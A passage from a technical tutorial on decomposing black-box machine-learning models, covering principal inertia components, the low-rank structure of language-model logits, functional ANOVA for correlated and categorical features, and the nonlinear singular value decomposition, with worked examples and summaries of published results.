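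A classifier with m labels has at most m - 1 non-constant components. The probabilities for each input add up to 1, so their deviations from their averages add up to 0, and any m - 1 deviations determine the last. For example, a classifier of the ten handwritten digits has at most nine non-constant components, regardless of the number of pixels or reference inputs. Functions of the input orthogonal to these nine and to the constant have no effect on the classifier's probabilities on the reference dataset.

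The method also needs probabilities, not just the chosen labels. If the analyst records only the label that a deterministic classifier chooses, every probability is 0 or 1 and the input determines every label score. If every label occurs, all m - 1 components then equal 1, so the method cannot rank them.

### A noisy AND classifier

Suppose the AND model now returns probabilities for two labels, "yes" and "no". It gives "yes" probability 0.9 when both features are +1 and 0.1 otherwise. The features are independent, as in the original example.

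| x₁ | x₂ | Probability of "yes" | Departure from average | f₁ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.73 |
| +1 | -1 | 0.1 | -0.2 | -0.58 |
| -1 | +1 | 0.1 | -0.2 | -0.58 |
| -1 | -1 | 0.1 | -0.2 | -0.58 |

The average probability of "yes" is (0.9 + 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.1)/4 = 0.3. With two labels there is only one non-constant component. The variance of the predicted probability is (0.36 + 0.04 + 0.04 + 0.04)/4 = 0.12, and dividing the departures by √0.12 gives f₁. Labels drawn from these probabilities are "yes" 30% of the time, so the variance of the label itself is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. The principal inertia component is the share of this variance that the input accounts for:

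λ₁ = 0.12/0.21 = 4/7

The label scores are 0.7/√0.21 = 1.53 for "yes" and -0.3/√0.21 = -0.65 for "no". The reconstitution formula gives 0.3 × (1 + 0.756 × 1.73 × 1.53) = 0.9 for the top row and 0.3 × (1 - 0.756 × 0.58 × 1.53) = 0.1 for the other rows.

For every binary classifier whose predictions vary, the function f₁ is the predicted probability minus its mean, divided by its standard deviation. The decomposition is exact and orthonormal, but f₁ gives the analyst no new information. For example, f₁ equals (x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂)/√3, but finding this formula requires the feature products from the earlier sections.

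The component λ₁ is more informative than the function f₁ because it measures how decisively the classifier separates the inputs. Without noise, the probabilities would be 1 and 0, and λ₁ would rise from 4/7 to 1, but f₁ wouldn't change. An inaccurate classifier can still have a high λ₁. Swapping the "yes" and "no" probabilities would make the AND model wrong most of the time without changing λ₁.

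The method can find more structure when there are at least three labels. Suppose a classifier reports how many of the two features are +1, giving probability 0.8 to the correct count and 0.1 to each of the others. It has two non-constant components:

| Component | Function of the input | λ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | x₁x₂ | 0.495 |
| 2 | (x₁ + x₂)/√2 | 0.445 |

These are the two functions that the SVD found for AND and OR, in the opposite order. Keeping only the leading component preserves the predictions for inputs whose features differ. When the features agree, the approximate probabilities are 0.45 for a count of zero, 0.10 for one and 0.45 for two, so the leading component alone cannot distinguish two positive features from none.

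### Estimating the functions when the table is too large

For a classifier with a moderate number of labels, the SVD of Q is a small calculation. Correspondence analysis is impractical when the analyst has only examples of inputs and labels, because it then needs a count for every combination of input and label, and with many features most of these counts are zero. Continuous variables are also a problem because they must be binned, and the result depends on the bins.

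Hsu and colleagues therefore designed the Principal Inertia Component Estimator (PICE), which consists of two neural networks. One network, the F-Net, takes an input and returns d numbers. The other, the G-Net, takes a label and also returns d numbers. Training minimises

-2‖C_f^(-1/2) C_fg‖ + average of ‖g‖²

Here C_f contains the average products of the F-Net's outputs with one another, and C_fg contains the average products of the F-Net's outputs with the G-Net's outputs, g. The bars around the matrix denote the sum of its singular values. The first term falls as the two networks' outputs become more strongly related. The second term prevents the G-Net from lowering the total by returning larger numbers.

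To turn the trained outputs into principal functions, the analyst subtracts their averages, rescales and mixes each network's outputs to make them orthonormal, and then uses one more SVD to match them in pairs. Hsu and colleagues compute this correction on the training sample and reuse it on test data, where the functions are only approximately orthonormal.

Hsu and colleagues apply PICE to a black-box classifier by replacing each observed label with a sum over all labels, weighted by the classifier's probabilities. They describe the result as a basis for "decomposing a black-box model using only a reference dataset". Once the F-Net is trained, the analyst can evaluate its functions on new inputs without querying the classifier. These functions are approximations, whereas the SVD of Q is exact on the reference dataset.

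Hsu and colleagues tested PICE on two artificial problems with known answers. For strings of five binary digits with random errors, all four leading correlations should have been 0.8, and the estimates ranged from 0.788 to 0.801. For Gaussian variables, the estimates were within 0.04 of the reference values. On 39,774 recipes from 20 cuisines, PICE gave a leading value of 0.91, compared with 0.45 for correspondence analysis on a table of ingredient combinations. The leading function separated East Asian from Western cuisines, with Indian food in between. This experiment decomposed the relationship between recipes and their recorded cuisines, not the predictions of a classifier.

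Later methods estimate the same functions in other ways. *Operator SVD with Neural Networks via Nested Low-Rank Approximation* (2024) trains neural networks to return the functions in order of their singular values. Ramos and colleagues use regression trees, which often suit tabular data. Their method approximates p(y|x)/p̄(y) - 1 by a sum of products φᵢ(x)ψᵢ(y). It improves the input functions φᵢ while holding the label functions ψᵢ fixed, then does the reverse, and repeats. A final step converts the products into orthonormal functions and weights. In their experiments on synthetic data, the method recovered the leading functions.

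### The outputs of language models

The limit of m - 1 components hardly restricts the analysis of a language model, because the model chooses each token, a word or part of a word, from a vocabulary that often has around 100,000 entries. The analyst can also treat longer continuations as outputs. *Towards Spectroscopy* (2026) uses the SVD of a table of contexts and continuations to define patterns, or "modes", of language. In a small example with two possible continuations, a capital letter and a new line, one mode describes the average continuation and the other contrasts the two. Contexts that clearly favour one continuation have large values on the contrast mode, while ambiguous contexts do not.

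Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025) measured how many components real language models need in *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models*. Each row of their tables is a "history", the opening of a text. Each column pairs a "future", a passage placed after the history, with a token that might follow it. Each entry is a logit, which is the token's log-probability after both passages minus the average log-probability over the whole vocabulary. Filling the table requires querying the model on new combinations of histories and futures.

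The largest tables had about 10,000 histories and 10,000 futures, mostly from Wikipedia. Histories and futures came from different articles, so the combined texts were usually incoherent. Tables covering the whole vocabulary would have been too large to store, so Golowich and colleagues kept the 50 most likely tokens for each future, which still left about 5 billion entries. They tested five trained models with 1 to 7 billion parameters, including Mamba, which has a different architecture from the others.

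The rank of a table is the number of components needed to reproduce it exactly. None of the tables had low rank in this strict sense, but their singular values fell roughly as a power law. The ith singular value was close to C/i^α, where C is a constant and α measures how fast the values fall. α was 0.536 for OLMo-7b, an open model with 7 billion parameters, and 0.374 for a smaller, untrained OLMo model.

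The threshold for the exponent α is ½ because the error after keeping r components depends on the squares of the remaining singular values, which fall as 1/i^(2α). If α is above ½, these squares have a finite sum even for an infinitely large table. For any desired relative accuracy, a fixed number of components is then enough, however many histories and futures the analyst adds. If α is below ½, the sum keeps growing with the table, and high accuracy requires a number of components proportional to the table's size. This would be impractical for a table of all possible histories, whose size grows exponentially with the length of the histories.

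The measured exponent, α = 0.536, is only slightly above ½. If the singular values continued to follow a power law with this exponent, halving the remaining squared error would require about 15,000 times as many components. Golowich and colleagues found nearly the same exponent in tables with up to 16 times fewer entries, which supports extending the law to larger tables. However, they note that the exponent tends to fall slightly as tables grow, and a modest further fall would take it below ½.

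A follow-up, *Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank* (Golowich, Liu and Shetty, 2025), reports similarly slow improvement. For a model with 1 billion parameters and 4,000 histories and futures, the average absolute error in the logits fell approximately as 1/r^0.1, where r is the number of components. Going from 5 components to 500 therefore removes only about 37% of the error. The paper also proves that an algorithm can efficiently learn a model whose logits are close enough to low rank, but the proof requires the error to fall much faster than this. "Close to low rank" describes how the error changes with the number of components, and doesn't mean that a few components are enough to describe a language model.

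The structure is still far from what chance would produce, since a table of independent random numbers has singular values of nearly equal size. The architecture of language models doesn't guarantee it either. Most models compute their next-token logits from an internal vector much shorter than the vocabulary, which limits the rank of a table with a single future. With many futures, the model computes a new vector for each combination of history and future, so this limit no longer applies.

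The singular vectors for the rows are orthogonal functions of the history. Golowich and colleagues centre the logits over tokens but not over histories, so these functions can have nonzero averages and may be correlated. The functions depend surprisingly little on the futures. Shuffling all the tokens among the futures made the futures nonsensical, but the leading functions still spanned much the same space. Different trained models also shared much of this space.

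Histories with similar rows often have related subjects. For each of ten histories, Golowich and colleagues listed the history with the closest row. A passage about an airstrip in Nigeria matched one about a Canadian military airfield, and a passage about a clergyman's career matched one about the career of a member of the Young Women's Christian Association. Other matches were less obvious, such as a passage on airline deregulation and one about a party with ties to the Greens.

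## How can components be tied to particular input features?

The functions that an SVD finds describe patterns in the outputs, and they often mix many features. Functional ANOVA (short for "analysis of variance") instead assigns each component to a particular feature or group of features. For a model with two features, it has four components:

f(x₁, x₂) = f₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + f₁₂(x₁, x₂)

Here f₀ is the mean output, f₁ and f₂ are the effects of single features, and f₁₂ is their interaction. A model with d features has 2^d components, one for each subset of the features. An analyst can plot a single-feature effect as a curve and a two-feature interaction as a heat map, but larger interactions are hard to display.

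The equation alone doesn't determine the components. For example, adding x₁ to f₁ and subtracting it from f₁₂ leaves the sum unchanged. Functional ANOVA settles this by requiring an interaction to contain nothing that its features could explain separately.

### Independent features

For independent features, Wassily Hoeffding gave explicit formulas in 1948:

- f₀ = the average of f
- f₁(x₁) = the average of f given x₁, minus f₀
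- f₁₂(x₁, x₂) = the average of f given x₁ and x₂, minus f₁, f₂ and f₀

Similarly, the component for a larger group is the average of f given the group's features, minus the components of all the group's smaller subsets. In the AND model with independent features, the average output is ½ when x₁ is +1 and 0 when x₁ is -1. Subtracting the mean of ¼ leaves x₁/4. The effect of x₂ is x₂/4, and subtracting the mean and both effects from f leaves the interaction, x₁x₂/4.

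Each of these components averages to zero over any one of its features when the others are held fixed, which makes the components orthogonal. For example, if we hold x₁ fixed and average the product of f₁ and f₁₂ over x₂, f₁ stays constant and f₁₂ averages to zero, so the product does too. The same argument works for any two components, because at least one of them depends on a feature that the other lacks. The covariances between components are therefore zero, and the variances of the components add up to the variance of the model.

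As before, the analyst drops any non-constant components that are zero and divides the rest by their lengths, which makes the components orthonormal. The resulting coefficients are never negative, so they don't show the direction of an effect. Two models can have the same coefficient for age even if the output rises with age in one and falls in the other. The normalised functions also differ between models, unlike the functions in a polynomial basis fixed in advance.

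### What goes wrong when features are correlated

In the ten reference inputs used earlier for Gram-Schmidt, the two features of AND have a correlation of 0.6. The average output is 0.8 when x₁ is +1 and 0 when x₁ is -1. The overall mean is 0.4, so Hoeffding's formula gives x₁ an effect of 0.4x₁, and likewise gives x₂ an effect of 0.4x₂. Each effect has a variance of 0.16, and the two variances add up to 0.32, which is more than the model's total variance of 0.24.

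The formula counts the overlap between the features twice. When x₁ is +1, x₂ is usually +1 as well, so the average given x₁ includes part of the effect of x₂. The interaction must then cancel the excess:

f₁₂ = -0.15 - 0.15x₁ - 0.15x₂ + 0.25x₁x₂

The components still add up to AND, but the supposed interaction contains single-feature effects with the opposite sign.

### Hierarchical orthogonality

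Charles Stone (1994) and Giles Hooker (2007) developed the version for correlated features, which requires only hierarchical orthogonality. The interaction of x₁ and x₂ must be orthogonal to every function of x₁ alone or of x₂ alone, but the effects of x₁ and x₂ need not be orthogonal to each other.

For AND with a correlation of 0.6, the components are:

AND = 0.4 + x₁/4 + x₂/4 + (x₁x₂ - 0.6)/4

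The interaction passes the test. Multiplying x₁x₂ - 0.6 by x₁ gives x₂ - 0.6x₁, which averages zero, and the same holds for x₂. The single-feature effects are the same as in the independent case, but the variance now has a fourth part:

| Part of the variance | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of x₁ | 0.0625 | 26% |
| Effect of x₂ | 0.0625 | 26% |
| Interaction | 0.04 | 17% |
| Covariance between the two effects | 0.075 | 31% |
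| Total | 0.24 | 100% |

Gram-Schmidt assigned most of the overlap to whichever feature came first. Functional ANOVA treats the features equally, but 0.075 of the variance can't be assigned to either feature alone. Normalising the components doesn't make them orthonormal here, because x₁ and x₂ still overlap.

An analyst who wants a single share for each component can use the component's covariance with the model's output. This gives 0.1 for each feature and 0.04 for the interaction, which add up to 0.24. However, these shares can be negative. For the model x₁ - ½x₂ with the same correlation, the total variance is 0.65, and the shares are 0.70 for x₁ and -0.05 for x₂. The share for x₂ is negative because x₂ offsets part of the effect of x₁.

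### When is the decomposition unique?

Hierarchical orthogonality determines the components only if the features aren't too strongly dependent. *Hoeffding decomposition of black-box models with dependent inputs* (Il Idrissi, Bousquet and colleagues, 2023) proves that, under two assumptions, every model with finite variance has exactly one such decomposition.

One assumption is that two groups of features share no information except the features they have in common, so neither group can determine the other. A dataset that records temperature in both Celsius and Fahrenheit violates this assumption, because an analyst could assign the effect of temperature to either column or divide it between them. One-hot encoding also violates it, because the other yes-or-no features determine the last one.

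The other assumption limits statistical dependence between features. For each pair of feature groups, Il Idrissi and colleagues take the highest correlation between a function of one group and a function of the other, excluding functions the groups have in common. They put the negatives of these correlations in a matrix with ones on the diagonal and require the matrix to be positive definite. Each correlation must therefore be less than 1, and the correlations can't be too high collectively. The matrix has a row for each subset of features, so twenty features give more than a million rows, and checking the assumption directly is rarely practical.

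The proof uses oblique projections. After subtracting the mean, an ordinary projection of AND onto the functions of x₁ gives 0.4x₁, because it includes the part of x₂'s effect that can be predicted from x₁. An oblique projection removes the other components without assuming they are perpendicular to x₁, and gives 0.25x₁. Il Idrissi and colleagues also propose four importance indices, which separate the influence of interactions from the influence of dependence between features.

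In *Generalized Functional ANOVA*, Ferrere and colleagues make a stricter assumption but obtain explicit functions. They require continuous features within fixed ranges and a joint density that stays between two positive constants. Every combination of values within those ranges must therefore be possible, which rules out data where, for example, systolic blood pressure always exceeds diastolic. Each basis function for a group of features is a product of Legendre polynomials, one per feature, divided by the group's joint density. Legendre polynomials are orthogonal when a feature is uniformly distributed between -1 and 1. Dividing by the density serves the same purpose as dividing by frequency, which the same research group did for features with two values.

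### Estimating the components from inputs and outputs

To estimate the components, Ferrere and colleagues need only a sample of inputs and the model's outputs for them. The analyst:

1. Standardises each feature and squeezes it into the range from -1 to 1.
2. Estimates the density of each feature and, if interactions are included, each pair.
3. Evaluates the basis functions on every input, up to a chosen polynomial degree.
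4. Selects a subset of the functions with a sparse regression method and fits their coefficients by least squares.

With polynomials up to degree ten and all pairs of features, there are 2,881 candidate functions for eight features and 324,811 for 81. The estimator therefore includes at most pairs, and sometimes only single-feature effects. Ferrere and colleagues tested it on boosted trees and neural networks trained on six datasets. The table gives the share of each model's variance that the decomposition reproduced and the time it took on a laptop.

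| Data | Records | Features | Boosted trees | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bike rentals | 17,379 | 8 | 92%, pairs, 9.8 s | 91%, pairs, 5.7 s |
| California house prices | 20,640 | 8 | 86%, pairs, 11.0 s | 88%, singles, 0.1 s |
| Census income | 48,842 | 14 | 91%, singles, 0.6 s | 94%, singles, 0.6 s |
| Electrical grid stability | 10,000 | 12 | 89%, pairs, 1.4 s | 95%, pairs, 1.4 s |
| Diabetes | 768 | 8 | 85%, pairs, 0.2 s | 99%, pairs, 0.2 s |
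| Superconductors | 21,263 | 81 | 86%, singles, 3.5 s | 89%, singles, 3.5 s |

These percentages are high, but a decomposition that reproduces 86% of the variance still has a typical error of 37% of the output's standard deviation. This may be accurate enough to describe a model's overall behaviour but not to explain a single prediction. Ferrere and colleagues argue that an explanation shouldn't reproduce all of the variance, because part of the residual is noise. But the residual is part of the model's output, and people affected by a prediction may care about it.

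Some of the residual comes from the estimator rather than from interactions among three or more features. Ferrere and colleagues also decomposed neural additive models, which contain only single-feature effects by design, so a perfect method would reproduce all of their variance. The estimator did so for the electrical grid and diabetes data but reproduced only 94% for house prices. The missing 6% must be estimation error, for example from the density estimates or the limit on polynomial degree.

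The diabetes results may also overstate fidelity, because the analysis measures it on the same 768 records used for fitting. Polynomials up to degree five for the eight features and all their pairs give 741 candidate functions, almost as many as there are records, although the selection step removes some of them.

Hierarchical orthogonality holds only approximately in the estimates. In the fits with pairs, the largest correlation between an interaction and the effect of one of its own features was just under 0.1, counting only interactions that account for at least 1% of the variance. Fits without interactions pass this check automatically.

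### Maximum Interpretation Decomposition

Maximum Interpretation Decomposition approximates the model with a sum of effects, each involving at most a chosen number of features. It minimizes the squared difference between this sum and the model, subject to hierarchical orthogonality. *midr* (Asashiba, Kozuma and Iwasawa, 2025) describes an R package that implements this method. The package estimates the effects at grid points over each feature's values. The timing tests used 25 grid points for single-feature effects and five points per feature for pairs.

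When several decompositions fit equally well, the package uses the one with the smallest sum of squared effects. For example, if x₁ and x₂ are always equal and the model's output is x₁, the package gives each feature an effect of half the output. This split is fair because the data can't separate the two features, but it doesn't show that the model ignores x₂.

Asashiba and colleagues tested the package on a neural network trained on 2,000 artificial records with ten independent features. The decomposition had ten single-feature effects and 45 pairwise effects. It left 0.12% of the network's variance unexplained on the training data and 0.53% on new data. Both errors are small, but the second is over four times as large, so an analyst using a decomposition on new inputs should measure its fidelity on inputs that weren't used for fitting.

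With 10,000 records, the calculation took about 0.3 seconds for two features. For sixteen features, most of the available least-squares algorithms took 18 to 55 seconds, but one took half an hour. The number of unknowns grows roughly with the square of the number of features, here from 75 to 3,400.

Asashiba and colleagues also tested the method on two nearly identical features. They gave the features a shared random value plus a little separate noise and generated outcomes from x₁ + x₂², with some noise added. They then trained 50 neural networks, each on 200 records. The networks behaved similarly where x₁ and x₂ were close but differed elsewhere, because there was no data there. Partial dependence, a common method that changes one feature in every record and averages the resulting outputs, gave distorted effects because it relied on these unrealistic combinations. Maximum Interpretation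 Decomposition produced effects close to x₁ and x₂² in every trial. It gives the same answer for any two models that agree on realistic inputs, so it can't be used to detect strange behavior on unusual ones.

### Single-feature effects that stand in for interactions

Dropping the interactions from a complete decomposition can give a different result from fitting only single-feature effects. Suppose x₁ and x₂ are independent ±1 features and the model outputs x₁x₂. The model ignores a third feature, x₃, which equals x₁x₂ in 90% of the reference data and −x₁x₂ in the rest. The complete decomposition has one component, the interaction x₁x₂, so dropping interactions leaves nothing. But the best approximation using only single-feature effects is 0.8x₃, which reproduces 64% of the variance.

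Stacked orthogonality requires interactions to be orthogonal to all single-feature effects, including those of features outside the interaction. To satisfy it, the analyst fits the single-feature effects first, then fits pairs to the residual, and so on. Each stage explains as much variance as possible, so the result is the most accurate simple summary of the outputs on the reference data. However, a feature can have a large effect merely because it is correlated with an interaction.

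Five of the twelve fits in the table above used only single-feature effects, so some of those effects may stand in for interactions. Including pairwise effects would prevent this in the three-feature example, but a pairwise effect can also stand in for a larger interaction.

### Decomposing tree ensembles

An analyst who can see inside the model may be able to estimate the components more accurately. *Tree Ensemble Explainability through the Hoeffding Functional Decomposition and TreeHFD Algorithm* (Bénard, 2025) describes TreeHFD, a method for models that add up the outputs of many decision trees. TreeHFD uses the splits in each tree, so it isn't a black-box method.

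A decision tree divides the inputs into regions and gives the same output throughout each region. TreeHFD uses the values at which a tree splits each feature to draw a grid. It then assigns each component one unknown value per grid cell and solves for these values by least squares. The equations require the components to add up to the tree's output on the reference inputs, and each interaction to average zero within every strip of the grid where all but one of its features stay in the same interval. Adding the results across trees gives the components of the whole model. Each problem stays manageable even when the dataset has many features, because a small tree uses only a few of them.

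Bénard tested TreeHFD on boosted trees trained on nine datasets with 4 to 81 features, using the effects of single features and pairs of features. The residual was between 0.1% and 3% of the model's variance. For California house prices it was 1%, compared with 14% for the black-box estimator of Ferrere and colleagues. The two boosted-tree models had different settings, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that much of the 14% was estimation error. The correlation between an interaction and the effects of its own features was at most 0.07 across the datasets. In a test with 5,000 inputs and 100 trees, TreeHFD took less than a minute on an ordinary computer.

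The components were easy to interpret in some cases. For house prices, the effect of longitude peaked clearly at the San Francisco Bay Area, and the interaction between longitude and latitude accounted for only 4% of the variance. For bike rentals, the main interaction was between the hour and the day of the week. Rentals peaked in the morning and evening on working days and in the middle of the day at weekends.

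Bénard also proves that a feature receives no components from a tree whose output doesn't depend on it, even if the feature is correlated with others that matter. However, a feature can have a single-feature effect even when the model's formula uses it only in a product. In one simulation, the formula includes x₃x₄, where both features are Gaussian with a correlation of ½. The correct decomposition gives each of them an effect of 0.4(x² - 1). If x₃ is far from zero, x₄ is likely to be far from zero in the same direction, so x₃ alone already predicts a large product. Hierarchical orthogonality assigns this predictable part to the single features. The effects therefore depend on the correlation in the reference data as well as on the model.

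### An exact method for categorical features

In *Exact Functional ANOVA Decomposition for Categorical Inputs Models*, Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues (2026) extend their earlier method from two-valued features to features with any number of categories. For each category except the last, they define a function that equals 1 for that category, -1 for the last category and 0 otherwise. These functions replace the ±1 features in the earlier formula. The result satisfies hierarchical orthogonality exactly, apart from rounding errors.

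If every combination of categories occurs, the coefficients are unique and can be found by solving a system of linear equations. The system has one equation per combination, so this is practical for up to about 10,000 combinations. The full calculation took 0.5 seconds for a car-rating dataset with 1,728 combinations and 54 seconds for a nursery-school dataset with 12,960.

When a dataset contains only a small fraction of the possible combinations of feature values, as most do, the method goes through the functions in order, starting with single-feature effects, and keeps each one that isn't a linear combination of those already kept. As with Gram-Schmidt, the result depends on the order. In one test, the model's output is the sign of x₁ - x₂ + ½x₃, and x₃ always equals x₂. The decomposition uses x₂ and leaves out x₃, although the formula contains both. If x₃ came before x₂, the decomposition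 would use x₃ and leave out x₂, with equally accurate outputs. Maximum Interpretation Decomposition would instead divide the effect between the two features.

Single-feature effects reproduced much less of the variance on large categorical problems:

| Model | Features | Functions kept | Variance reproduced | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, poker hands | 10 | 76 | 0.3% | 1.8 s |
| Random forest, Connect-4 positions | 42 | 83 | 45% | 10 s |
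| Neural network, Dota 2 matches | 113 | 112 | 36% | 23 s |
| Neural network, handwritten digits | 784 | 674 | 54% | 10 s |

In the poker example, the features are the rank and suit of each of five cards. Nearly all the variance comes from interactions because the type of hand depends mainly on whether ranks match or follow in sequence, and a single card gives almost no information about this.

For the digits, adding interactions between nearby pixels raised the share to 77% with 2,500 functions and 86% with 10,000. The larger calculation took 15 minutes, and 10,000 functions are too many for a simple explanation.

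The effect of one pixel also has little meaning by itself. *Hoeffding Concept Bottleneck Models with Applications to Overhead Images* (Bénard, Arfib and colleagues, 2026) replaces pixels with concepts such as "beak". A model trained on images and text scores how well each concept matches an image. Boosted trees then predict the label from these scores, and TreeHFD decomposes the trees. The analyst can plot how the evidence for "bird" changes with the score for "beak". However, the method decomposes a new classifier built on the concepts, not an existing image classifier.

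### When low-order terms are not enough

Most of these methods stop at pairs, on the assumption that interactions among three or more features are usually small. The results for house prices and bike rentals support this assumption, but it can fail even for a simple model. For example, an AND of ten independent ±1 features outputs 1 only when all ten are +1. Its functional ANOVA has 1,024 components of equal size, including the constant. The ten single-feature effects and 45 pairs are 55 of the 1,023 non-constant components, so they account for 5.4% of the variance. An analyst who kept only these terms would conclude that the model is very complicated.

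Written as a product, the same model is short:

AND = ½(1 + x₁) × ½(1 + x₂) × … × ½(1 + x₁₀)

Such a product of single-feature functions is called separable, and the analyst can display it as one curve per feature. Because a separable component can involve any number of features, a sum of a few can describe some high-order interactions that would need an enormous number of functional ANOVA terms. The deep polynomial expansions described earlier save space in a similar way.

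If the features are independent, the analyst can also recover individual functional ANOVA components from the product. Averaging over the other nine features replaces each of their factors with ½, which leaves (1 + x₁)/1,024. Subtracting the mean output of 1/1,024 gives the effect of x₁, which is x₁/1,024.

Separable components lack some of the advantages of functional ANOVA. They aren't always orthogonal to each other, so the variance of their sum may not equal the sum of their variances, and each may combine a constant, single-feature effects and interactions. The curve for one feature's factor also doesn't show how much that feature affects the output, because the effect depends on the other factors. In the AND product, the factor for x₁ rises from 0 to 1, but changing x₁ changes the output only when the other nine features are all +1.

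## What does the nonlinear singular value decomposition do?

The nonlinear singular value decomposition (NLSVD) describes how strongly a model can amplify its input. It measures this by the gain, the largest ratio of the output's Euclidean length to the input's. Because the gain is a maximum, a single example can determine it, whereas the earlier methods average over the reference dataset.

The underlying theorem first appeared in control engineering in 2025. Brown and colleagues applied it to neural networks a year later and gave an algorithm for black-box models.

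An ordinary SVD writes a matrix as UΣVᵀ. When the matrix acts on an input, Vᵀ rotates the input, Σ stretches or shrinks it along perpendicular axes, and U rotates the result. A nonlinear model can also bend and fold its inputs, which no rotation can do. The NLSVD therefore replaces Vᵀ with a nonlinear map v, called the lift:

f(x) = UΣv(x)

### The theorem and its construction

Suppose a model has d features and m outputs, gives a zero output for a zero input, and has a finite gain. The theorem guarantees that the model can be factorised into:

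- U, an m × m matrix whose columns are orthonormal
- Σ, a matrix with positive gains σ₁, …, σₘ on its diagonal, followed by d columns of zeros
- v, a map that turns the d features into m + d numbers, keeps the length of every input and never gives two inputs the same result (it is injective)

The lift needs the extra numbers because models discard information. For example, the model f(x₁, x₂) = |x₁| gives the same output for (3, 4) and (-3, 4). The lift has to map these inputs to different vectors, so it stores the difference in entries that Σ multiplies by zero.

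The proof constructs the three parts directly:

1. For each output, find its own gain αᵢ, the largest value of |fᵢ(x)|/‖x‖, where ‖x‖ is the length of x.
2. Choose σ's large enough that α₁²/σ₁² + … + αₘ²/σₘ² is less than 1.
3. Make fᵢ(x)/σᵢ the ith entry of v(x), for each of the m outputs.
4. Fill the other d entries with the input itself, multiplied by the number a(x) that gives v(x) the same length as x.

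By Pythagoras, a(x) is the square root of

γ(x) = 1 - [f₁(x)²/σ₁² + … + fₘ(x)²/σₘ²]/‖x‖²

and step 2 ensures that γ(x) is positive. Σ multiplies the first m entries by the σ's and drops the rest, which returns the model's outputs exactly. U can simply be the identity matrix. The last d entries of v(x) point in the same direction as x, and the whole vector has the same length as x, so x can always be recovered.

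For |x₁|, the output is never longer than the input and equals it at (1, 0), so the gain is 1. Step 2 allows any σ above 1, such as 1/0.9. The input (3, 4) has output 3, so the first entry of the lifted vector is 3 × 0.9 = 2.70. Then γ is 1 - 2.7²/25 = 0.708, and a is 0.842. Multiplying the input by a gives 2.52 and 3.37, so

v(3, 4) ≈ (2.70, 2.52, 3.37)

This vector also has length 5. Multiplying its first entry by σ gives the output, 3, and stretching its last two entries to length 5 gives back the input, (3, 4). The input (-3, 4) has the lifted vector (2.70, -2.52, 3.37), which differs only in its second entry, which Σ discards.

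The lift keeps each input's distance from zero but not the distances between inputs. The two inputs are 6 apart, while their lifted vectors are 5.05 apart. The rotation Vᵀ in an ordinary SVD preserves every distance and angle.

The σ's aren't unique either. With σ = 2, the first entry for (3, 4) would be 1.5 and the other two would be larger, but the factorisation would still be exact because the lift contains the model's own outputs. Computing v for a new input therefore requires the model's output for that input, and the lift is no simpler than the model.

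### Which models qualify?

Few models give a zero output for a zero input. A classifier, for instance, assigns some probabilities even to a blank image. Close to zero, the ratio of output to input would then grow without limit. The solution is to choose a reference input x⋆, the anchor, and decompose the changes from it:

f⋆(h) = f(x⋆ + h) - f(x⋆)

Adding f(x⋆) back recovers the original output. The gains depend on the anchor. For the model x² with inputs between 0 and 1, the gain is 1 if the anchor is 0 and 2 if the anchor is 1, where the curve is steepest.

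Brown and colleagues prove that the anchored gain is finite if the model is Lipschitz, meaning the output never changes by more than some fixed multiple of the change in the input. The smallest such multiple is the Lipschitz constant. Most standard layers have one, and multiplying the layers' constants gives an upper limit on the constant of the whole network.

| Architecture | Conditions |
|---|---|
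| Feedforward, convolutional and residual networks | Standard layers with fixed weights |
| Transformers | Bounded inputs, fixed length and a fixed attention mask |
| Models for sequences of varying length | A maximum length, with padding or separate treatment of each length |
| Diffusion image generators | Bounded inputs, with the time steps, prompt and random noise held fixed |

The restrictions on transformers come from attention, the operation that combines information across tokens. Standard attention isn't Lipschitz when its inputs, the vectors that represent tokens, are unbounded. However, *How Smooth Is Attention?* (2023) proves that masked self-attention, the type used in most language models, is Lipschitz when these vectors are bounded and the number of tokens is fixed. Someone who can only send text to the model would have to choose how to turn it into numbers, and the gains would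 depend on that choice.

A Lipschitz model always has a finite gain, but a model can have a finite gain without being Lipschitz. For example, a decision tree isn't Lipschitz because its output jumps at the boundaries between its regions. But if the anchor lies inside a region, the output doesn't change near it, and the gain is still finite. Almost any practical model therefore has an NLSVD, so we learn little about a particular model from the fact that it has one.

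### Estimating gains from a reference dataset

Exact gains are hard to obtain even with full access to a network. *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks* (2018) proves that computing the Lipschitz constant exactly is NP-hard, so no efficient method is likely to work for every network. The paper also calculates upper limits from the weights, but these are extremely large for image classifiers such as AlexNet. It leaves open how close they are to the true values. Even the exact Lipschitz constant is only an upper limit on the anchored gain.

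A black-box analyst can instead take the largest ratio observed on data. In Brown and colleagues' algorithm, the analyst:

1. Runs the model on the reference dataset.
2. Records the largest value of |fᵢ(x)|/‖x‖ for each output, as the estimate of αᵢ.
3. Sorts the outputs from the highest gain to the lowest. U is the matrix that returns them to their original order.
4. Sets each σ to the estimated gain times √(m/(1 - ε)), where ε is a small safety margin.
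5. Computes the lift as before.

The factor √m allows for all the outputs reaching their maximum at the same input. It can make the σ's much larger than the gains. With ten outputs and ε = 0.1, each σ is 3.3 times the observed gain. In an ordinary SVD, the largest singular value equals the matrix's gain. Here, σ₁ is an upper limit on the model's gain, and only if the estimates are high enough.

Sampling can underestimate a gain but never overestimate it. *MaxGain* (2018), which limits gains during training to make networks generalise better, similarly notes that sampled pairs of inputs give only a lower bound on a Lipschitz constant. If the analyst can compute gradients, which show how the output responds to small changes in each feature, they can search for inputs with higher ratios. The search starts from the reference inputs with the highest ratios and repeatedly adjusts them to increase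 the ratio.

Brown and colleagues tested both approaches on classifiers for two image datasets, MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (clothing). The classifiers were designed so that the singular values of the final layer limit the gains, which provided a known standard for comparison.

| Method | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 held-out images | 63.7% | 64.0% |
| The same images plus gradient search | 97.1% | 95.8% |

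The percentages are the average estimated gain as a share of the corresponding singular value. Sampling alone missed over a third of that value. But an analyst with only black-box access would have to estimate gradients by changing one pixel at a time, which takes at least 784 extra queries per step for a 28 × 28 image. The gradient search may also end at images that look nothing like digits or clothes. An analyst who cares only about realistic images might reasonably prefer the sampled gains.

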